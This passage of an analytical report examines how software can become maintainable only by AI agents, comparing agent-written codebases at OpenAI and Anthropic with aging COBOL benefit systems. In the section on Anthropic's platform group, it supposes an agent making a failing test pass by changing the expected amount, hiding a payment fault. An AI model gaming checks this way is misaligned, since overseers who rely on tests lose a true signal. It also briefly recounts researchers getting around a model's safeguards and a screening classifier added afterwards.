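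A large COBOL migration with published figures for errors, cost and time would be better evidence than any benchmark. The most ambitious recent announcement is still a plan, and it covers legacy code in general. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that the network equipment maker Cisco has given one engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years, though the headline refers to two engineers. If Cisco succeeds, it will show that AI can greatly reduce the labour of rewriting code. But one or two people could not read all the new code, so the rest of Cisco's staff would have to learn it some other way.

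Promises of cheaper migration also give owners who haven't started a reason to wait. But an agency can benefit from better tools later only if somebody there can still judge their output. It could use AI now to document the old system while its remaining experts are available to correct the AI's mistakes.

### Understanding restored, or code nobody has read

An agency could use AI to rebuild its knowledge of how its COBOL system works. A model would draft a new manual from the code, and staff would check each rule against the law, consult the retired programmers and resolve exceptions such as the one for canneries. The agency might then keep its COBOL, because staff could safely change it again, or replace it with a new system built from a clear list of requirements.

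It could also have agents translate the whole system, confirm that the payments match and switch off the mainframe. Claimants would notice no change, but the cannery exception would still be unexplained, and neither the remaining COBOL experts nor newly hired Java programmers would know the new program. If they could not change the system safely and in time without AI agents, it would be agent-only, even though it was written in a popular language.

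The second course is cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs on the Vals AI test cost an average of $46 per migration and took a little over three hours. Those programs are far smaller than a state's benefit system, but as systems grow, paying people to read the code gets expensive much faster. Someone who carefully read 1,500 lines a day, 230 days a year, would need about 25 years to read 8.6 million lines, the size of Wisconsin's system in 2020. A manager under pressure to finish has little reason to pay for that reading once the tests pass.

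However, people can understand a system without reading every line. By Naur's standard, programmers understand it if they can explain it, justify it and judge how to change it. Documentation alone did not give the programmers in his compiler example that ability, but an AI model can also answer questions and show people the relevant code. This could help newcomers learn a system faster, provided they do some of the work themselves and don't just approve the model's answers.

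An agency can check whether its staff have learned enough by having a programmer predict the effects of a change before an agent makes it. A programmer who understands the system will foresee, for example, that cutting the child allowance to $12.50 would produce the forbidden 50 cents.

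## How software becomes maintainable only by AI agents

An owner can end up with an agent-only system without choosing to, just by letting agents write code faster than its staff can read it. Suppose the fictional benefit agency retires its COBOL and has AI agents write and maintain the replacement, under the direction of five engineers. Each engineer reads 300 lines of code an hour and can spare ten hours a week for it:

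```
Read each week      = 5 × 300 × 10     =    15,000 lines
Written each week                      =    50,000 lines
Unread each week    = 50,000 − 15,000  =    35,000 lines
Unread in 50 weeks  = 50 × 35,000      = 1,750,000 of 2,500,000 lines
```

Each engineer would have to read for 33 hours a week to keep up. If the agents stopped writing after 50 weeks, the engineers would need more than two years to read the backlog. The actual reading load would be somewhat lower, because agents replace some of their own code before anyone needs to read it.

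The engineers adapt by reading the riskiest changes and accepting the others if the tests pass. They also get less practice at finding faults, because agents do most of the repairs. Then the legislature changes a benefit rule with two weeks' notice. An engineer needs 100 hours just to read the 30,000 lines they must understand before changing that rule, while an agent might finish the whole change in an afternoon. The agency gives the job to the agent, so no engineer learns that part of the system. Since agents now make nearly all the changes, the agency organizes the code and its documentation for agents and stops paying to keep them convenient for people. Eventually its staff can't make an urgent change on their own.

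There is good evidence that agents already write more code than people can comfortably review, but the evidence that staff lose the ability to step in is weaker and more mixed.

### A million lines with none written by hand

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the best-documented example, an internal product at OpenAI. The team started in late August 2025 with an empty code repository and a rule that no person would write any of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the tools for maintaining it. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

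The team merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes), averaging about 670 lines each, not counting lines that Codex later replaced. Each engineer handled 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading them all at 300 lines an hour would have taken nearly eight hours a day. The team made human review optional and left almost all reviewing to agents, which commented on each other's changes until none had further objections. *Zero Human-Written Code*, ZenML's summary of the project, goes further and lists "zero human code reviews" as one of the project's rules.

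The team also designed the code for Codex to read. An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat or in someone's memory, so the engineers had such decisions written into the repository. A file of roughly 100 lines points the agent to everything else. Automatic checks limit which parts of the program may depend on which others. Codex sometimes wrote its own version of a function already available in a public library, because it could then inspect and change all of the code. Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't always suit human taste, as long as it is correct and later agents can work with it.

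Much of this would help people too. The benefit agency's programmers had no written record of decisions to consult when they came across the exception for employer 4471. At OpenAI, an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. Firm boundaries between parts of a program reduce how much anyone has to read before changing it. Code that suits agents may therefore be easier for a newcomer to follow than much of the code people write in a hurry. But by Naur's standard, nobody can understand a program from good documents alone, without also working with it.

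Codex also copied bad patterns already in the code. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until there was too much. They then wrote down general rules and set agents to find and correct violations. People can approve most of these corrections in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of such a system holds up over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, argues that tools like these should direct human effort to where it matters most, and need not aim to remove it.

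### A compiler, a coding tool and a platform

Other large agent-written programs are easier to inspect. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents at Anthropic write a compiler from scratch in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. One person reading 300 lines an hour would need about eight full working weeks to read it all.

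Carlini put most of his effort into tests instead. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he had an established compiler, GCC, build most of it and the new compiler build the rest. If the result failed, the fault was in the part the new compiler had built. This method required a compiler he could already trust. An agency replacing a COBOL system can similarly check the new system's payments against the old one's. Near the end, new features and fixes frequently broke existing features, and he couldn't remove all the remaining limitations. Carlini, a former security tester, called it "a real concern" that programmers might deploy software they had never personally verified.

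An expert could still read the result. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, comparing it to a competent textbook implementation. This is good evidence that agents can write code that people understand. But compilers are well understood, and Lattner already knew what each part should do. Someone reading a benefit system's code would also need to know the law and the agency's history.

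By October 2026 agents were writing most of some commercial products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Nobody could keep a complete mental model of Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines either, but when people wrote such systems, at least one person had worked through each part.

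Anthropic's platform engineering group, which had about 200 people in summer 2026, has gone further. Its head, Katelyn Lesse, said in October that Claude wrote all of the group's code, according to an article in the Chinese outlet DoNews, *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (Yang, 2026). Engineers still design the systems and decide how to verify them. For example, when the group moved a large codebase from Python to Rust, people designed the checks, and agents wrote the components and did much of the detailed verification.

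Anthropic also lets agents repair tests without human involvement, which could be risky where staff rely on tests instead of reading the code. For example, if the benefit agency has a test that expects a payment of $312 and a faulty change produces $312.50, an agent could make the test pass by correcting the program or by changing the expected amount. Changing the expected amount would remove the only warning of the fault. Lesse said Anthropic was considering how to let agents change the main code directly, and that its engineering managers were still very cautious about it.

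### How much of the code AI writes

The leading laboratories have disclosed high shares of AI-written code, but they count different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers code the company merges into its main codebase. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a figure for new code from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

| Organisation | Code counted | AI-written share | Date |
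|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines merged into the company's codebase | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | About 90% | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | The platform group's code | 100% | October 2026 |
| Google | New code, which engineers then approve | 75% | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | One internal product | 100% | February 2026 |

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. At Google, the share was 50% in autumn 2025. It is probably lower outside the AI laboratories. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025, but that figure is self-reported and includes code that people partly wrote.

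Such figures have been misleading before. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this and objected to counting code as AI-written merely because AI had helped produce it. Anthropic's later figure of 80% is more carefully defined. It counts only merged lines that the company can attribute to Claude, whereas its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments.

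Even a reliable figure for the share of code that agents write doesn't show how much of the code people understand, because an engineer may study every line an agent writes or none of them. The volume of code is a better indicator. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Someone who spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 40 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read the unnecessary lines.

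### Reviewers fall behind

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. When the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is useful, since the original engineers had missed them all, but the rest would still have got through.

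The problem extends beyond programmers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

At most companies, however, people still review code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of work at 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but reviews took longer, included more comments and led to revisions more often, so firms' output of software did not rise in proportion. These firms were scrutinizing code more, the opposite of what OpenAI's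 team did. The delays also give managers a reason to cut review, particularly if a competitor has done so without visible trouble.

Agents can also do work that would otherwise not get done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Only agents could do this job in time, and that did not depend on the company's engineers becoming less skilled.

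### Skills lost and skills gained

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 people who regularly programmed in Python up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library for running several operations at the same time. None of the participants had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

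The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who worked by hand, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. In the paper, the difference is also listed as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is large either way, and it was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill an engineer most needs to check an agent's work. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time.

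The way participants used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
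| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The last three groups scored about as well as people without AI, or better. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able participants may have asked better questions. The trial also measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, not how years of supervising agents affect an experienced engineer. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people using agents don't even have to write detailed questions.

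A much larger study also suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records with entry to contests that prohibit AI. The results are consistent with those contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding people who use it instead of practising. A manager who sees only AI-assisted work can't easily tell these two groups apart, because both can produce the same code.

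Many professionals report that AI has expanded what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. They also reported learning new skills and writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads so that AI could use it. At Anthropic, engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors and to learn about the codebase. These are self-reports, and people who feel more capable may still be unable to work without AI. But an agency whose engineers use agents to learn the system could understand it better than it ever understood its COBOL systems.

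Agents may also make knowing the subject more useful relative to knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers, and those who knew more about their subject succeeded more often. A policy officer who knows benefit law might therefore direct an agent well without reading any code. That would preserve knowledge of the rules, but it wouldn't help the agency change the software without the agent.

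There may also be too few new engineers learning the system. Yang reports that junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical workforce between early 2025 and 2026, and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. Anthropic can recruit experienced engineers trained by other companies, but if most employers did the same, fewer people would be trained.

### Whether people can change what AI wrote

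*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether people can maintain AI-assisted code, and it found no harm. One group of developers added a function to a web application, some with AI and some without. Another 75 people then each extended a randomly assigned version without AI. Most of the participants were professionals. Those who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others, and the two groups' finished code was almost identical in quality.

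The 37-minute difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with AI-assisted code being anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower to extend, so the experiment rules out a very large slowdown but not a moderate one. However, functions that were already complicated got worse in 55% of the extensions of AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the extensions of other code.

The larger limitation is that Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Half of the AI-assisted developers added 123 lines or fewer, which the next person could read in under half an hour. The result is reassuring about small amounts of code that a developer supervised closely, but it can't show what happens when the next person receives a million lines that nobody has read.

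*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending their own work. It contained 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent received new requirements and the code from the previous stage but no record of the earlier conversation, much like a programmer who inherits a system. Hidden tests checked the new functions and all the old ones.

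The researchers measured how far a program's complexity was concentrated in functions that were already complicated, which they called erosion. They used this formula, in which a function's complexity is roughly the number of decisions it contains plus one:

```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / total mass
```

A program might have one large function, with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and ten small ones, each with complexity 4 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 160, and the small ones have a combined mass of 160, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a new type of benefit by inserting more branches into the large function, that function might grow to complexity 24 and 144 lines. Its mass would then be 288, and erosion would rise to 64%. The next person to change the function would have more exceptions to consider,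 as in the old benefit program.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 68%, compared with 34% in 473 open-source projects. Telling agents to avoid needless code made their programs much cleaner at the start, but in most cases didn't slow the decline. The best model passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem without an error. The share of stages at which models passed the tests of the main functions fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end, perhaps partly because later stages were harder.

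The comparison with people is less clear than those averages suggest. Erosion also increased in 53% of the human projects. Each stage of the test adds a whole new function, while one human change may be a small repair, so agents' code is likely to change faster per step. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and some were improving. Average erosion fell from 73% with GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT 5.5, although it rose slightly between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. By May 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as easy to understand and build on as their colleagues' code. Their employer sells Claude, but they work with both kinds of code every day.

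If newer agents still let complexity build up, a long-lived system could become hard for both agents and people to change. Its owner would then have no safe way to change it. OpenAI uses clean-up agents to try to prevent this, but five months is too short to tell whether they will succeed.

### Is OpenAI's product agent-only?

Whether OpenAI's staff could change their million-line product safely and in time without agents depends on the change. They could probably correct a fault in one part without Codex. An engineer might need to read a few thousand lines, which takes a day or two. The engineers designed the product's structure, its documents are in one place, and automatic checks would flag many mistakes.

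A security flaw that affected many parts of the product would be much harder to fix. If the fix required reading a tenth of the code, or 100,000 lines, seven engineers working full-time would need more than a week just to read it, so they would need agents to finish in two days. The product therefore probably meets the definition for urgent changes that affect much of the code. Lopopolo doesn't report any attempt to work without Codex, so this is an inference from the size of the code and the team. The consequences would be limited, because the product's users are mostly OpenAI's own staff, who could manage without it for a while.

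An owner can become dependent on agents by leaving code unread, and also by hiring only as many people as it needs when agents do most of the work. Seven people would struggle to make a rushed change across a million lines even if the code were excellent and they had read all of it once. Without agents, OpenAI would have needed a much larger team to build the product, and that team would have been available to maintain it.

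No benefit agency, tax authority or bank has disclosed an essential system that meets this definition. The documented cases come from companies that develop the agents and employ some of the world's best programmers. These cases and the lack of other disclosures are weak evidence about systems elsewhere, because owners don't have to report how much of their code agents write or how much of it their staff have read. An owner could most directly test whether its staff can still maintain a system by having them make a real change against a deadline with the agents switched off. None of the agent developers has published the result of such a test.

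## How far the two kinds of dependence are alike

An agency whose staff can't make an urgent change to its software needs outside help, whether that software is 50-year-old COBOL or a million lines that agents wrote last year. The two cases differ in who can help, how fast, and who can withdraw the help. For now, this report assumes that the AI has no aims of its own, so it tries to do what its users ask and sometimes fails.

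| | COBOL system | Agent-only system |
|---|---|---|
| How the owner loses understanding | Experts leave and manuals go out of date | Staff accept code they haven't read |
| How fast | Over decades | Within months |
| Who can maintain it | A few experienced people | Any capable model, with people directing it |
| Adding maintainers | Slow: hiring and training | Fast, given access and money |
| Predictability of maintainers | Steady habits, and some warning before they leave | Results vary from run to run and from model to model |
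| Who controls the supply | The experts, their employers and contractors | A few AI developers and the governments over them |
| Cost of relearning | High, though AI now lowers it | High without AI, and rising as the code grows |

### Sensible steps and other people's losses

In the fictional agency where five engineers direct a group of agents, 35,000 lines of code a week go unread. Reading them would take about 117 hours a week, which is full-time work for three more engineers. If each costs $150,000 a year, a manager who doesn't hire them saves $450,000 in every year without a crisis. Officials who put off replacing COBOL also saved money in each year without a crisis.

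People who take such steps often know the risk. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* Most interviewees also used agents to write their own software. Some described accepting code they didn't understand because it worked and they had to keep moving. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said. Lyu and colleagues call this "comprehension debt". The programmer who added the exception for employer 4471 was also in a hurry, but understood the line when writing it.

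In both cases the software keeps working, so the dependence stays hidden until something outside the software changes and the code must be updated. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) gives the year 2000 date problem as an example. Agent-written code is just as exposed to such changes. An agency with COBOL and an agency with agent-written software could each pay every claimant correctly for years, then have two weeks to update its software for a new law.

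Claimants would also bear the losses, as they did in 2020. They can't choose an agency whose staff read its code, and the manager who saved $450,000 would still have an income if payments stopped. This is an inference from who is harmed by delays today.

### Maintainers that can be copied

When an expert on an old system retires, the owner may lose knowledge that nobody else has. Owners don't lose a model in this way, and with enough money they can have dozens of copies running the same day. New staff, like those Wisconsin hired in 2020, need time to learn the rules, but each new copy has the original's full ability from the start.

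Copies of a model also have the same weaknesses. If one copy overlooks the field that silently drops the cents, a second copy checking the work may well overlook it too. A second person is more likely to notice what the first missed, so sixteen copies are less of a safeguard than sixteen programmers.

A model can explain code whenever someone asks. IBM reports that a national social insurance organisation used IBM's AI to look for unneeded COBOL code and cut the time from about eight hours to nearly 30 minutes. This is a vendor's best case, and finding unneeded code is easier than judging the effects of a change. Still, the example shows that AI reduces the old dependence on people like Jed Wagner, the sole maintainer of the veterans' appeals system. The owner of a COBOL system can now buy some of the explanation that only such people used to provide.

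An explanation based only on the code leaves out the reasons behind it. Lyu and colleagues interviewed a developer who could ask a coworker why something had been written a certain way, but said that "the model has no way to ask". The reasons behind agent-written software can be lost even faster than those behind COBOL systems. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) found that such software often cannot be traced to the prompts and model versions that produced it. An owner who throws away the prompts loses a record of those reasons, like the benefit agency without the lawyer's file on the cannery.

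This loss is much easier to avoid now than it was in 2003, though. A COBOL programmer had to write a separate explanation, while an agent's instructions are already text that the owner can save with the code. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, about 84% of practitioners rated writing recurring project knowledge into standing instructions for agents as effective. So an agent-only system could have a better record of the reasons behind it than most COBOL systems do, if the people who direct the agents state those reasons.

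### Code that outgrows its readers

A manager told Lyu and colleagues that AI-generated code at one organisation had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. At the projected rate, agents would take about 17 days to write as many lines as Wisconsin's whole unemployment system had accumulated over 50 years by 2020. Much of the new code may be short-lived or unnecessary, and the manager could not say what it was worth, but people could not plausibly read it as fast as agents would write it.

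Growth on this scale changes what it costs to relearn a system. After 50 weeks, the fictional agency has 1.75 million unread lines. If its five engineers drop everything else and read full-time, they get through 60,000 lines a week, while the agents write another 50,000:

```
Agents keep writing:  1,750,000 / (60,000 − 50,000) = 175 weeks
Agents stop:          1,750,000 / 60,000            ≈ 29 weeks
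```

The engineers need more than three years to catch up, or about seven months if the agency stops changing its software. A benefit agency can't stop for seven months, because the law keeps changing. The owner of a COBOL system may have more old code to read, but engineers can read it faster than it grows.

Agents are also less predictable maintainers than people. Colleagues know an experienced programmer's habits, but an agent can produce different results from the same request, and its supplier can replace the model behind it. Lyu and colleagues call the second problem "change nothing, change everything", because an agent can behave differently after an update even if the team using it leaves its code, prompts and tools alone. They studied people who build agents as products, who notice such changes more than most users would. An agency would face a milder version of the problem. Its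 benefit program would calculate the same payments after a model update, since the program itself would not have changed, but the agent making the next amendment might have different strengths and weaknesses from the one that made the last.

### Nineteen days without two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), who recounts these events in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that this was the first time the government had used export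 controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, called the weakness grave. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Whichever side was right, customers lost access until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

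The harm was small because few organisations can have come to depend on a model that had been out for three days, and all of Anthropic's other models remained available. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that stopped because the older models were much less accurate at the task. It recommends software that can switch between models, and models that run on the owner's own machines. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that runs on its owner's machines, but the best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones.

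Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the method Amazon had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. The owner of a system maintained by Fable 5 could therefore regain access to the model and find it less useful for fixing faults.

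A second supplier helps only if the same government doesn't restrict both. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Because the model was new, the limit took nothing away from existing users. Federal agencies had already faced a broader loss of access in February, when President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. An agency that relied on Claude for maintenance would have had to change supplier for reasons unrelated to its software.

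An owner can't easily plan for such orders. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), another Lawfare article, described a licensing system in October that existed in practice although the government had not published its framework. It was still unclear which models the framework covered. Owners outside the United States have more reason to worry, since the June order was aimed at foreigners. A technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

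COBOL programmers retired one at a time, mostly with notice, and no government could have removed them all at once, as it could an AI model. But withdrawing a model, like losing the programmers, would not stop an agency's payments, because software that agents wrote keeps running without them. The owner would lose only the ability to change it.

### The 2020 shock on an agent-only system

If the fictional agency had its agent-written system, its five engineers and today's agents in March 2020, it would see claims surge, its website slow down and Congress pass the CARES Act.

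If the agents are available, there is no shortage of programmers. Agents can find and rewrite the code that is slowing the website, provided the agency can rent more computing capacity. They can write a separate path for the self-employed in an afternoon and test it over the next few days.

Congress also would not have needed the flat $600 if every state had had such a system. It could have done what many of the drafters wanted and raised the share of past wages that benefits replace, without paying anyone more than their old wage.

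Even with faster programming, an agency would have to decide why a worker left a job and whether a driver's stated income is real. It could give those decisions to AI as well, but Michigan's false fraud findings show the risk of doing so without checks. Long delays were common in 2020 even in states without COBOL, so faster programming would have removed only part of the delay.

The new danger is that a mistake could reach claimants before anyone notices it. Suppose 3% of the agency's 400,000 claimants had two jobs, and the agent replaces the wages from only one. On the first payday the agency underpays 12,000 people. The agent's tests pass because it wrote them from the same misreading of the law, and the rule is too new for there to be old results to check against. A COBOL programmer could have made this mistake too, but it would probably have affected only one state. If all 53 state and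 territorial systems relied on the same model, the mistake could appear in many of them in the same week. A policy officer could catch it by calculating a few unusual claims by hand, which takes hours and requires no programming.

Suppose that access to every capable model ends on the day Congress passes the act. The engineers can still rent more capacity for the website, and they can probably add a flat $600. Building the scheme for the self-employed is much harder. If it affects 30,000 lines of code, an engineer needs two and a half weeks of full-time work just to read them.

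That is about as long as the withdrawal of June 2026 lasted, so the agents would return just as the engineer was ready to start writing. A 19-day delay would hurt, but claimants whom states paid late in 2020 typically waited about five weeks. A short loss of access would therefore do less harm than the old systems did, though a loss of several months could do more. Colorado brought back a former programmer who knew its COBOL system, but none of the fictional agency's former staff ever knew its code.

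A complete loss of access is also less likely than a partial one. In June 2026 the agency could have switched to an older model the same evening, but it would then have depended on a less accurate model when its staff were busiest and least able to check the work.

The prospect of losing access to agents would also affect the law. If Congress had to plan for some states being without them, it would again choose a rule that the slowest state could apply quickly, such as paying everyone the same $600.

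Governments have no obvious reason to restrict AI models during a pandemic, but a wave of cyberattacks might give them one, because models that find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The agency would then need its agents to repair flaws across millions of lines of code just when a government was most likely to limit access to them. Owners of COBOL systems never had this problem, because a crisis that increased demand for programmers gave nobody a reason to ban them.

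### Is AI-written code the next legacy code?

Krouse (2025), in *Vibe code is legacy code*, argues that AI-written code can be legacy code from its first day. He defines legacy code as code that nobody understands, and "vibe coding" as having AI write software without looking at the code. He does not object to vibe coding small programs that nobody will maintain, but he compares vibe coding a large system to giving a child a credit card. When the software breaks, the owner can only ask AI to repair it, which he likens to paying off one card with another.

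Lyu and colleagues describe developers who already work in the way he warns about. They no longer understand their code, give each fault back to an agent, and rely on tests to check the repair. Only 54% of the practitioners surveyed rated this as effective, the lowest figure among the twelve practices in the study. But the comparison to a second credit card holds only if the debt keeps growing. If newer models repair more damage than they add, the debt shrinks even though no person has read the code.

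Measurements of actual maintenance give Krouse less support. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people in the same 100 open-source projects, following each file for at least six months. The agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files in the first month, and the gap narrowed later. Over the whole period, people and agents made 181 bug fixes to the agents' files and 284 to the people's files.

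If agent-written code were as troublesome as Krouse thinks, one would expect more repairs. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some files may hardly be used. COBOL programmers left the cannery exception alone because they found it hard to understand. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files, which suggests that they could still maintain them. That share is probably too high, because Sawada and colleagues identified agents by account name, so changes that people made with AI under their own names would count as human. The files also date from before August 2025, when agents wrote much less code.

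*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers far more code, with 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes) in 6,299 repositories, and concludes that AI coding assistants create hidden maintenance work. Together, the two studies suggest that agent-written code takes work to maintain but is not unusually fragile in its first months. Neither study examined a system whose owners had stopped reading the code.

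Other writers expect AI to end the problem. *Entering Technical Debt's ZIRP Era* makes the strongest claim, that the interest rate on technical debt (the future cost of shortcuts in code) is "now zero" because AI makes repairs so cheap. The evidence is against a rate of zero. When Orlanski and colleagues tested agents that kept extending their own programs, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, though the best model's stages cost only about $1.50 each.

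Charlie Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, says technical debt now lasts only until the next model comes out, and he has each new model clean up his company's code. But he concedes that code can get too tangled for either people or agents to understand. Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest tech debt*, argues that if AI improves faster than the mess grows, cleaning up later takes less work than cleaning up now, so the debt has a negative interest rate, though he calls waiting a gamble.

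The fictional agency shows how large the gamble is. Suppose that cleaning up its code would cost $1 million at the end of the first year, and that the amount of code doubles in the second:

```
Cost per line falls 60%:  $1m × 2 × 0.4 = $0.8m   (interest rate −20%)
Cost per line falls 30%:  $1m × 2 × 0.7 = $1.4m   (interest rate +40%)
```

Waiting saves money only if the cost per line falls by more than half in a year. Such a fall has been possible recently, but the calculation leaves out the risk of a shock before the clean-up. Owners who postponed replacing COBOL often left out the same risk.

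The two sides also disagree about which costs AI reduces. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) says that modernisation stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI "flips that equation". *Code Was Never the Asset* holds that AI cuts the cost of producing code but not of understanding it. The tests of AI-written documentation show that AI does lower the cost of finding out what a piece of code does, as Anthropic says. But people need to do some of the work themselves to learn how to judge the next change.

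Some developers hope to avoid the legacy problem by not keeping code for long. One developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues proposed preserving the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and having AI regenerate the program when needed. Lyu and colleagues call this "regenerative software", and 67% of their survey respondents thought it would be effective. A benefit agency would have to keep a complete list of rules, with a reason for each, outside the program. Doing so would end the legacy problem, because the code would no longer be the only full record of the policy. It would also require the kind of work that agencies stopped doing when they let their manuals go out of date.

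Even with good specifications, people initially have less reason to trust a new version than the old one. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, which gives banks' COBOL cores as an example of software that nobody can safely change, points out that code in use has survived testing, review and real workloads. Users also come to rely on behaviour that no specification mentions, such as the order of items in a file. The Vals AI results support this argument, since hardly any of the translated modern programs were completely correct.

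tianpan.co's *The Rewrite Is Cheap Now. Being Right Isn't* (2026) likewise argues that agents have removed the slow part of rewriting and left the question of whether the result is correct. It reports that the average cost of a mainframe modernisation programme fell from $9.1 million in 2024 to $7.2 million in 2025. The figure is second-hand, but a fall of about a fifth is what one would expect if writing code had become much cheaper and checking it had not.

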